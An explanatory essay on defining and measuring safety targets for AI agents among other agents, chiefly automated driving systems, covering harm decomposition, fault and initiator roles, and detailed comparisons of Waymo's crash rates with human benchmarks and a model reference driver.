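# Setting safety targets for AI agents whose harms depend on other agents' conduct

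## Why an agent among others cannot promise zero harm

A safety target for an AI agent sets how much harm is acceptable in the course of the agent's work, and how to count it. Engineers are used to setting such targets for machines that work alone, such as a limit on how often a boiler bursts. It is harder when the machine works among *other agents*, meaning the people and machines whose conduct, together with the AI's, decides whether harm occurs. Delivery robots on pavements and programs that trade for their owners both work among other agents, but the longest record of rules, crash data and disputes concerns the *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as certain streets or weather.

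Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, gave a simple illustration of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, drew a car with other cars all around it. They call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time, and the central car has no such action. It can brake, and the driver behind may run into it. It can hold its course, and a neighbour may swerve. Nor does it help to forbid the car from getting into such a position, because every highway with more than two lanes will put it there. The ban, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". (Even that is not quite enough, since people also drive into parked cars.)

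Better software does not change this. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) accept the argument in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* and frame driving as a decision theory problem. What happens next on the road depends on every road user's action, and the automated car chooses only its own. The argument assumes that other drivers may behave badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that their rules and assumptions would prevent all accidents if every road user kept to them, but a car on today's roads cannot count on that.

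### Expected harm and its parts

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions in each situation. Here π denotes the AI's policy, and σ denotes the policies of all the other agents. *Exposure* is the amount of activity over which one counts harm, such as miles driven or tasks done. Expected harm per unit of exposure is a function H(π, σ), and the developer chooses only π.

A safety target also needs a definition of harm. ISO 26262, a central car-industry safety standard, covers only injury to people, while a more general ISO guide includes damage to property, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. Without a definition, a target could cover injuries alone or property damage as well.

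To work with H, engineers split it up by kinds of *conflict*. A conflict is a situation that ends in a collision unless someone changes what they are doing. Researchers in Lund, Sweden, were already sending trained observers to look for such situations in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Zajíc (2012). Summing over the kinds of conflict k gives

H(π, σ) = Σₖ fₖ(π, σ) × qₖ(π, σ) × sₖ(π, σ)

Here fₖ is the number of conflicts of kind k per unit of exposure. The *conditional failure rate*, qₖ, is the share of those conflicts that end in harm, and sₖ is the average severity of that harm. Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen 500 times in a million miles and 1 in 250 of them ends in a collision. Cut-ins then lead to two collisions per million miles, and multiplying that rate by the average severity of those collisions gives the amount cut-ins add to H.

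The method is older than driverless cars. In *Estimation of Target Crashes and Safety Benefits*, a US government presentation on driver-assistance systems, Najm adds up the crashes that a system would avoid in each pre-crash scenario. The estimate uses two ratios that compare driving with the system to driving without it. One compares how often the conflict arises, and the other compares how often a conflict leads to a crash. A system that halves both frequencies leaves a quarter of the crashes. Najm handles severity separately.

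The agent has nearly full control over only one part of this sum, which is how often it starts a conflict itself by running a red light or moving into an occupied lane. Even this control is incomplete because brakes and sensors can fail. The agent has partial control over much of the rest. It can meet fewer of other people's mistakes by keeping longer gaps or choosing quieter roads, lower qₖ by reacting sooner, and lower sₖ by reducing its speed before impact. It cannot control whether the driver in the next lane is drunk, how heavy the oncoming truck is or how frail the pedestrian is.

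The frequencies fₖ depend on how the vehicle drives, so they cannot simply be measured with human drivers and then applied to the machine. Putze and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study. A car that leaves a long gap ahead has more time to brake, but more drivers may also cut into the gap. Because σ stands for rules of reaction, the same people will act differently when π changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this point to criticize simulators. A simulator may predict crashes accurately for one driving policy but fail for a new one that, once in a hundred million times, makes an odd move that confuses human drivers, because the simulator has no model of their confusion.

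*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW developed its first "eyes-off" driving system, classes the behaviour of other road users as an uncertainty that more data cannot remove. For example, collecting more data does not make a pedestrian any less likely to appear in the lane. That is right, but a car can still change the risk of a collision by how it drives. If it slows down beside a row of parked vans, it is less likely to hit someone who steps out.

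The *irreducible risk floor* is the harm that would remain under the best policy that still does the agent's job, given how others behave. It is the minimum of H(π, σ) over all policies π that do the job, with the other agents' conduct σ held fixed. Without the requirement to do the job, a car could reach the minimum by staying in the parking lot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly ask that a driving policy be "useful", since an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Estimating the floor is a separate and difficult problem.

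### Who starts the conflict

*Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo, sorts the parties to a traffic conflict into two roles. The *initiator* creates the conflict by being the first to do something surprising, meaning something a well-informed third party would not expect in that traffic. The *responder* has to react to it. One driver can hold both roles in quick succession. If car A pulls out at a junction and car B brakes for it, forcing car C to brake too, then B is the responder to A and the initiator towards C.

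Starting a conflict is also different from being at fault for it. Their example is a driver who brakes hard for a child in the road and gets hit by a tailgater. The braking driver initiated the conflict, but the law would typically put all the fault on the tailgater. When several parties have been careless, many legal systems apply *comparative negligence*, which divides the loss according to each party's share of the fault.

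Suppose a fleet has 100 harmful events over some fixed mileage, and the agent started the conflict in 20 of them while somebody else did in the other 80. If the developers halve the agent's own errors, 90 events remain. If they eliminate those errors altogether, 80 remain. Even then, to cut the original total in half they would have to prevent 30 of the 80 events that others set off, which calls for quite different engineering.

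The *involvement rate* is the number of harmful events the agent took part in per unit of exposure, whoever was at fault. Halving the agent's errors lowers it by 10 percent. The *at-fault rate* counts only the events for which the agent is responsible under a stated rule. If the rule is that whoever started the conflict is at fault, the same improvement lowers this rate by 50 percent, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

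For some crashes the real split is more lopsided than 20 to 80. Kusano and colleagues studied US records from 2016 to 2020 of urban crashes between a passenger vehicle and a pedestrian crossing the road. The vehicle initiated 26 percent of the minor crashes, 14 percent of the serious ones and 10 percent of the fatal ones. They inferred these roles from crash database categories, without video, and pedestrians who died could not dispute the driver's account, so the last figure may well be too low. The categories also don't show whether an alert driver could have stopped in time. Still, a developer who worked only on the vehicle's own mistakes would not address most of this harm.

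A simulation suggests that crashes are harder to avoid as the responder than as the initiator. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software, one at a time. As the initiator, the software avoided all 52 crashes. As the responder, it avoided 82 percent of 39 crashes, made another 10 percent less severe and left 8 percent unchanged. In all the unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, which is about as close as the data come to the surrounded car in the Mobileye drawing.

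The perfect score deserves limited weight because Waymo was testing its own product, and a system designed to obey speed limits and red lights will naturally not repeat the crashes of people who ignored them. The responder figures are more informative, although Scanlon and colleagues ran only one version of each crash and warn against reading the results as a full estimate of safety impact.

### Three kinds of target

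Because H depends on people the developer does not control, a safety target can sensibly take more than one form. The forms in use are limits on outcomes, rules of conduct and comparisons with someone else.

A limit on outcomes caps the rate of harm. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a cap for each level of severity, which limits how often any type of scenario may produce events at least that severe per unit of time in use. Such a limit counts every reduction in harm, however the agent achieves it, but does not measure how much of the remaining harm the agent could have prevented. The same car and software might meet the limit in a quiet suburb and exceed it in a city full of reckless drivers.

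The best-known target of this kind comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who put the present rate at one death per million hours of human driving and suggest that society will want one per billion hours from machines. If just 1 percent of today's deaths come from conduct that the automated car can do nothing about, those alone amount to ten deaths per billion hours, ten times the limit. The target can then be met only by excluding deaths that other people cause, which makes it a limit on the rate of at-fault deaths and requires a rule for assigning fault.

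A rule of conduct specifies what the agent must do, regardless of the outcome. It rewards behaviour that the agent controls, but does not count harm that occurs while the agent obeys. The leading example is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that the Mobileye paper introduced. RSS defines safe distances and the responses required when a distance becomes unsafe. It formalises five plain maxims, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for the reasonable mistakes of others. One maxim extends well into the responder's role because it requires the car to avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

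Regulators write rules of this kind too. A 2020 presentation on the website of SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving, sets out the requirements for automated lane-keeping systems. The system must not cause any collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if, once that car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the time left before impact exceeds the closing speed (in metres per second) divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. If a car cuts in at that speed one second before impact and a crash follows, the system has not broken the cut-in rule.

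A comparison checks whether the agent does better than a benchmark, which is someone else doing the same work. It misses any harm that the benchmark also causes. The benchmark can be a whole population of human drivers or a *reference driver*, a model of a human driver placed in the same situation as the AI. Waymo's model driver is sober and watching the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) requires the software to match or beat this model in each group of related scenarios, but not in every scenario. One reason is that the model has an unfair advantage, because it tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best result counts. Waymo was still using the model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to reconstructed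 fatal collisions.

Two terms from driving regulation recur in arguments over all these targets. *Positive risk balance* requires that the system cause less total harm than the human activity it replaces. People usually state it in terms of deaths, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which would add injuries and perhaps property damage, and mentions stricter options such as comparing the system only with unimpaired drivers. *Absence of unreasonable risk* requires that no risk remain that society would judge unacceptable. Waymo decides this for each new deployment, and Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues describe the decision in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* as an assessment of the remaining risk.

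A system can have a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes less harm overall than human drivers, and still pose an unreasonable risk. For example, human drivers might kill 100 people over some mileage, including 15 pedestrians, while an automated fleet kills 60 people over the same mileage, including 30 pedestrians. The fleet would have a positive risk balance, but many would call it unreasonable to double the danger to pedestrians. An influential industry white paper defined safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but apparently aimed for a positive risk balance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says, fairly, that the link between the two could be clearer.

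The law has a similar mixture. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN regulation on lane-keeping systems and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving performance as the baseline. But the UN regulation does not limit that baseline to human driving in the conditions where the system operates. BMW's system, for example, drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, while the average human driver mostly drives in other conditions.

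## Measuring the agent against the human population

The simplest benchmark for an automated driver is everyone else on the road. Researchers divide the fleet's crashes by the fleet's miles, do the same for human drivers in the same places, and compare:

rate ratio = (fleet crashes ÷ fleet miles) / (human crashes ÷ human miles)

A ratio of 0.32 means that the fleet crashes 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers. Both rates in the ratio normally count every crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault. Researchers have to make several decisions to get the four numbers in the formula, and one wrong decision can change the result more than fivefold.

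### Building the comparison

The first decision is what to count as a crash. American companies that run automated vehicles must report crashes to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers, by contrast, generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is injured or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas.

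Ignoring the difference in which crashes get reported reverses the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024, in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's raw rate is over 80 percent higher. Waymo mainly corrects for this by counting only outcomes that both sides are likely to report, such as a deployed airbag. Teoh and colleagues instead went through the fleet's reports and discarded the trivial ones.

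An injury crash also needs a definition. On its public Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo counts any crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into a Waymo's lane. The collision with the Waymo did not cause the rider's injuries, but the company counts the crash because the police records used for the human figure would include it too.

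Mileage is harder to obtain than crash counts because no national rule requires companies to report it. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other companies publish little or nothing. As a result, nobody can compute a comparable crash rate for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, even though its crashes are in the federal database. The good results below are for Waymo only and are not evidence about driverless cars in general.

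Researchers take human mileage from government traffic estimates for the cities where the fleet operates, since crash rates differ a lot from place to place. They also match the road types. Both studies discussed here leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven few or no driverless miles.

A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile in the human population, not the number of crashes per mile. In 2022, US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A fleet's records cover only its own cars and miles, so they count crashes per mile as each driver experiences them. A fleet that crashed exactly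 as often as the average American driver would have a rate of 3.3, and an analyst who compared it with 1.9 would wrongly call it 74 percent more dangerous. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes and not vehicles.

Waymo points out a different problem with counting injured people per mile. The rate falls as a fleet grows, even though each car crashes as often as before. In a larger fleet, two of the fleet's cars are more often in the same crash, so the same number of injured people is divided by more fleet miles.

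NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage. Correcting for the missing injury crashes means dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes, but not for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. Teoh and colleagues left the human figures unadjusted. They instead used the fleet's crash reports to judge whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name.

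Finally, a taxi fleet does not drive where the average resident drives. It goes where the passengers are, which tends to be the dense part of town, and dense areas have more crashes per mile. Waymo therefore divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and computes

human benchmark = Σᵢ wᵢ × rᵢ

where rᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of the fleet's miles driven there. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The ordinary city average is 3. For a fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark is 5.

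Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that introducing the method in October 2024 raised the human injury benchmark for all its cities combined from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, or 29 percent, and the airbag benchmark by 18 percent. The change makes Waymo look better, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The method does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark would be too low for a fleet that drives more night hours than the average driver.

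The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, published in 2025 by researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organisations, sets out good practice for these comparisons and is being developed into an international standard. Under the checklist, researchers should reconcile differences in crash reporting and align the two sets of data as closely as they can. They should also report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal increases in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts crashes by 50 percent, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts them by only 25 percent. Two of the three IIHS authors helped to write the checklist alongside Waymo's researchers, so the two studies are separate but come from people who have worked together.

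### Results from Waymo and IIHS

Waymo's data through June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmarks, 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with a little over 1,000 expected at the benchmark rate, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. The miles driven are still too few for a separate finding on deaths.

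The IIHS study is smaller and older, and it counts crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents involving several companies. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, plus two with unusable descriptions. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, and 64 happened with no human driver in the car.

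Those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.32 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81 percent lower than the human rate of 1.49.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, fleet / human | Difference | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes per million miles, fleet / human | Difference |
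|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | not covered | |
| All areas | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result in the IIHS study rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the "3 percent higher" figure is little evidence of a real difference.

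The combined IIHS figure is slightly flawed because it pools the human data without weighting cities by Waymo's mileage. Los Angeles accounts for two fifths of the human miles but a tenth of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there would lower the combined human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84, and Waymo's rate would still be 67 percent lower.

### Two human crash rates for San Francisco

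San Francisco is more troubling because two estimates of its human injury crash rate differ by more than a factor of five, even though both cover driving on surface streets in an area labeled San Francisco. In Waymo's data, human drivers there are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, the highest rate of the five areas. In the IIHS study, the rate is 1.27, the lowest of four.

Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and IIHS does not. Multiplying Waymo's benchmarks by 0.68 removes that correction.

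| City | Waymo's human injury benchmark | Without the correction for unreported crashes | Human injury rate in Teoh and colleagues | Ratio that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

The two teams agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles. This may be partly luck, with other differences cancelling out, but it suggests that they mean much the same thing by a human injury crash. Their disagreement in San Francisco is mostly due to local factors.

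The difference in time period explains little of the gap between Waymo's human benchmark and the IIHS figure for San Francisco. Judging by the labels on Waymo's 2025 data files, its benchmark is from 2022, while the IIHS figure covers 2022 to 2024. The IIHS rate for 2022 alone was 1.39, and Waymo's benchmark is over three times as high. The IIHS rate fell to 1.09 in 2024, when the official mileage for the region jumped 29 percent while injury crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting.

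Geography is the remaining explanation. The IIHS figure covers the whole San Francisco urbanised area, including Oakland and other nearby places, although Waymo's cars stayed mostly within San Francisco County in those years. Waymo's figure covers the counties where it operates, weighted towards the streets where its cars drive. If the weighting has the same effect in San Francisco as it had across all cities in 2024, it accounts for a factor of about 1.3, and the choice of area must account for most of the rest, a factor of about 2.5. Waymo has published no weighting factor for San Francisco alone, but readers could calculate the split from its downloadable data, which list human crashes, human miles and fleet miles for each cell.

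California's crash records also often lack coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues had to match many crashes to the region by place name and may have missed some. But they used the same method in Los Angeles, where the two sources agree, so missed crashes are probably not the main cause.

The human benchmark also changes over time. It was 7.47 in Waymo's data through December 2025 and 6.71 six months later. Waymo gives no reason for the drop, but it reported unifying its Bay Area service area during those months. If its cars now spend more time in quieter places, the weighting will automatically lower the benchmark, as it should.

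The disagreement over human crash rates matters less for the verdict on Waymo because the fleet's rate depends on the same choices about what to count. Waymo puts its own San Francisco injury rate at 0.67, more than double the 0.31 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, partly because Waymo counts every alleged injury. The IIHS study generally left out cases such as a person who complained of pain and then left the scene. Waymo's broader definition adds crashes to both the fleet's rate and the human rate, so although the two human rates differ fivefold, the fleet has 90 percent fewer injury crashes by Waymo's figures and 76 percent fewer by the IIHS study's. Even if the least favourable number is taken from each source, Waymo's 0.67 is 47 percent lower than the IIHS figure of 1.27 for human drivers, and that comparison is unfair to Waymo in almost every respect.

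For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, the San Francisco result is much weaker. The 35 percent reduction is based on 25 crashes, and allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 percent. The human figure includes the suburbs, so it probably understates the danger of the streets where Waymo drove. IIHS calls the wider region a reasonable comparison because people drive all over it, but Waymo's taxis did not.

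### Whether "safer than human" means anything definite

If two careful teams can produce estimates that differ fivefold for how often people in one city get into injury crashes, a sceptic may doubt that "safer than human" has any fixed meaning. Whether the agent or the human counts as safer could depend on choices the phrase doesn't specify.

Some of the apparent reversals, including the one in Austin, come from small numbers of crashes. Another is in the IIHS data on cyclists, where Waymo's cars had 19 percent more crashes with cyclists per mile than human-driven vehicles. That figure is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher. In Waymo's later and larger data, injury crashes are 84 percent lower in Austin, and injury crashes involving cyclists are 86 percent lower overall. These are not exactly the outcomes IIHS counted, but neither reversal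 looks likely to last.

Occupancy is a more serious problem, because a human-driven car always has somebody in it, whereas 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty and had no occupants to injure. Only 19 percent of the crashes with empty Waymos involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45 percent of the crashes with occupied ones. If the rate for occupied Waymos had applied to all 64, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's advantage on this measure would then shrink from about 75 to 66 percent, close to its advantage for crashes in general.

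Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags in its cars fire whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags deployed are 95 percent below the human benchmark. This is good evidence against the suggestion that empty seats explain the whole result, but it doesn't settle whether empty miles should count as exposure. A city that cares about moving people might prefer to count crashes per mile with a passenger. Nobody publishes the necessary mileage, but if half of Waymo's miles were empty, its San Francisco rate in the IIHS study would double under that measure to about 3.1, above the human 2.4. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, so a fair comparison would need to account for their empty miles as well.

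A related objection is that robotaxis could add traffic, and more miles at a lower crash rate can still mean more crashes. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80 percent to cancel its benefit, but that calculation is wrong. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, the fleet could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before total injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train ride replaces no human driving, so it adds some crash risk from the first mile. The effect on total crashes therefore depends on which trips the taxis replace, which the crash rate does not measure.

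Vehicle age also affects the comparison. Waymo runs modern cars, while the human benchmark includes many older ones without automatic braking. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims that it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. The newer cars did have fewer claims, but the difference was small compared with Waymo's lead.

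The claim that an automated driving system is safer than human drivers is incomplete until it specifies an outcome, a unit of exposure, a human population, a set of roads and a period. With these specified, it is as definite as any other statistical claim, and it can be false. Waymo makes a fairly careful version of the claim, that its system is safer than the overall human driver population in the areas where it operates, measured by crashes of a given severity per vehicle mile. People make a similar comparison when they say that one country is richer than another, although income per head and income per hour worked sometimes rank countries differently.

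The benchmark and methods need to be chosen before the analyst sees the data, because an analyst who chooses them afterward can usually find a combination that makes the agent look good. Waymo has published its benchmarks and methods in peer-reviewed journals, and its crash and mileage files are public. It has also changed its methods over time. In October 2024 it thanked two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for feedback that led to some of that month's revisions. One revision added several crashes with injuries of unknown severity to Waymo's own count. Another introduced the weighting by location, which raised the human benchmark.

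In June 2025 Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its main page, though the figures could still be downloaded. Waymo said that California police data miss many crashes without injuries, which makes cities hard to compare. That reason is reasonable, but the change also removed the broader kind of crash from the main page, and IIHS later found a smaller advantage on its own version of that measure. A regulator who wanted a firm target would do better to fix the list of outcomes in advance and not let the company choose which ones to display.

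The best defence of the claim is the size of the effect. Waymo's benchmark for human injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times too high for the difference to disappear. The correction for unreported crashes and the weighting by location together raise the benchmark by a factor of about 1.9, if the 2024 figure for the weighting still holds. If both were removed, Waymo would still have 66 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

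The IIHS result has a similar margin, even though it depends on three people's judgement of often vague and partly redacted descriptions. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate. The researchers counted 64 and set aside 308 as not reportable, so they would have had to be wrong about 139 of those. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal records of all the companies, and found them in 16 percent of the crashes they had classed as not reportable. If 16 percent of Waymo's 308 were added back, its rate would still be about 44 percent below the human rate.

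Critics have also said that there is too little data. When Waymo had 22 million miles, NBC Bay Area reported that transport experts warned firm conclusions might be premature, and noted that people had driven some 15 trillion miles over the same time. The caution was reasonable for rare outcomes, but the share of all driving is the wrong test because uncertainty in a rate ratio comes almost entirely from the smaller group. Once the human data cover a few billion miles, adding trillions more barely reduces the uncertainty. Whether there is enough data then depends on how many crashes the fleet has had and how much its rate differs from the human rate, and for injuries Waymo now has ample data.

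A lower crash rate than the human population's is evidence of a positive risk balance, but it doesn't show that a fleet is safe enough. Teoh and colleagues say so directly, and Waymo treats whether a fleet is safe enough as a separate question. The population is also a rather low bar. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, describes the human drivers in the comparison as people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention".

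It is hard to compare the machine with sober, attentive drivers only, though one might prefer that comparison. Police records identify many of the drunk drivers who crash, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles that people drive drunk without crashing, and nobody has good local figures for those. There is no suitable public data for professional taxi drivers either. Researchers have therefore had to build a model of a good driver to compare with the machine.

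## Measuring the agent against a model driver in the same situation

To use a reference driver, engineers run the automated driving system through a simulated conflict, then run a model of a human driver through the same conflict and compare the outcomes. This method doesn't require an estimate of miles driven, but the result depends on how the engineers modelled the human driver.

In the sum for expected harm, this test compares the two drivers' conditional failure rates (qₖ) and severities (sₖ), but leaves out how often each would get into the conflict (fₖ).

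The best-documented reference driver is Waymo's NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Waymo (2022) describes using it before removing the human driver in Phoenix and San Francisco, and on new software releases since. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes a driver who is neither sleepy nor intoxicated and who watches the path ahead through the windshield throughout the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real person manages this all the time. However, the definition does not require the driver to be especially skilled or cautious.

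### How NIEON reacts

Older models gave drivers a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected event. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that this fails because people react faster in more urgent situations. Across published experiments in which a car ahead brakes, average response times ran from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars accounted for 88 percent of the variation.

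The modeller first has to decide when the driver's response time starts. In a laboratory it starts when a light comes on, but real conflicts often have no such moment. Suppose a car approaches on a side road at constant speed and fails to give way. The driver on the main road has seen it for some time and expects it to yield. Its speed never changes, but at some point it can no longer stop comfortably, which contradicts that expectation. NIEON starts timing at this first piece of surprising evidence. A brake light is surprising on an empty freeway but not on a car approaching a red signal.

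The next step is to measure how fast the evidence builds up. Annotators watching video mark a second moment, when the conflict has become plain. For a braking car ahead, that is when the angle it fills in the driver's view is growing by 0.05 radians per second. (A car 1.8 metres wide, closing at 10 metres per second, reaches that rate about 19 metres away.) The interval between the two moments is the *ramp-up time*, and the fitted rule for rear-end conflicts is

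response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The modelled driver responds after about 0.9 seconds if the car ahead brakes so hard that the ramp-up takes half a second, and after about 2.0 seconds if the ramp-up takes three seconds.

Engström and colleagues fitted this line to just 36 crashes and near-crashes, from a project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 Americans. They call the exact threshold of 0.05 "somewhat arbitrary". Two people marked the key moments by hand. Waymo has fitted similar models to other data for other kinds of conflict. NIEON uses a single typical response time for each situation, so many attentive drivers would react sooner than the model.

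Scanlon and colleagues describe the last step, the evasive action, in detail. The modelled driver's braking increases by 30 metres per second squared each second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes a little under 0.3 seconds. When swerving, the driver aims for a point four metres to the side while braking, with sideways acceleration capped at 6.4 metres per second squared. Most of these limits come from what people did in real crashes and near-crashes. The model tries three manoeuvres, and the simulator rejects any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb or a sign.

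### Sixteen conflicts from Chandler

The main published test of NIEON appeared in April 2026 through SAE, the engineering society. It reuses the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo had released a version of the paper in 2022, so the software tested was already about four years old at publication.

Of the 39 simulations with Waymo's software as the responder, the study sets aside three in which another car hit the Waymo car from behind. In 20 of the others, the software avoided the collision through ordinary driving, such as slowing early. In the remaining 16, it had to brake or steer hard, and Scanlon and colleagues ran NIEON in those.

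| Outcome in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk, compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The gap is wider for injury risk than for collision counts. The software left 7 percent of the original risk and the model left 16 percent. Both avoided a collision in all seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches. The whole difference came from nine conflicts at intersections, where the software prevented five collisions and the model three. In all six of the model's collisions, another driver had turned left across its path, and in three of them the model hit the other vehicle before beginning to react. The software did better in each of the six, mainly because it responded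 sooner.

Sixteen cases is very few, and only two of them had a collision with one driver but not the other. The software avoided the collision both times, but if each driver had been equally likely to be the one that avoided it, the same driver would have done so in both cases half the time. If the 16 cases are treated as a random sample, the software's 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate from 48 to 93 percent, and the model driver's 10 with a rate from 35 to 85 percent.

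The injury result is firmer, since if each collision were a coin toss, all six would favour the same side only about 3 percent of the time. But the six collisions were variations on one manoeuvre, so they weren't independent tests. The study is decent evidence that Waymo's software reacts faster than an attentive person when somebody turns left in front of it. It can't establish a failure rate for conflicts in general. It also uses only crashes that human drivers had, and automated cars may get into conflicts that human drivers don't.

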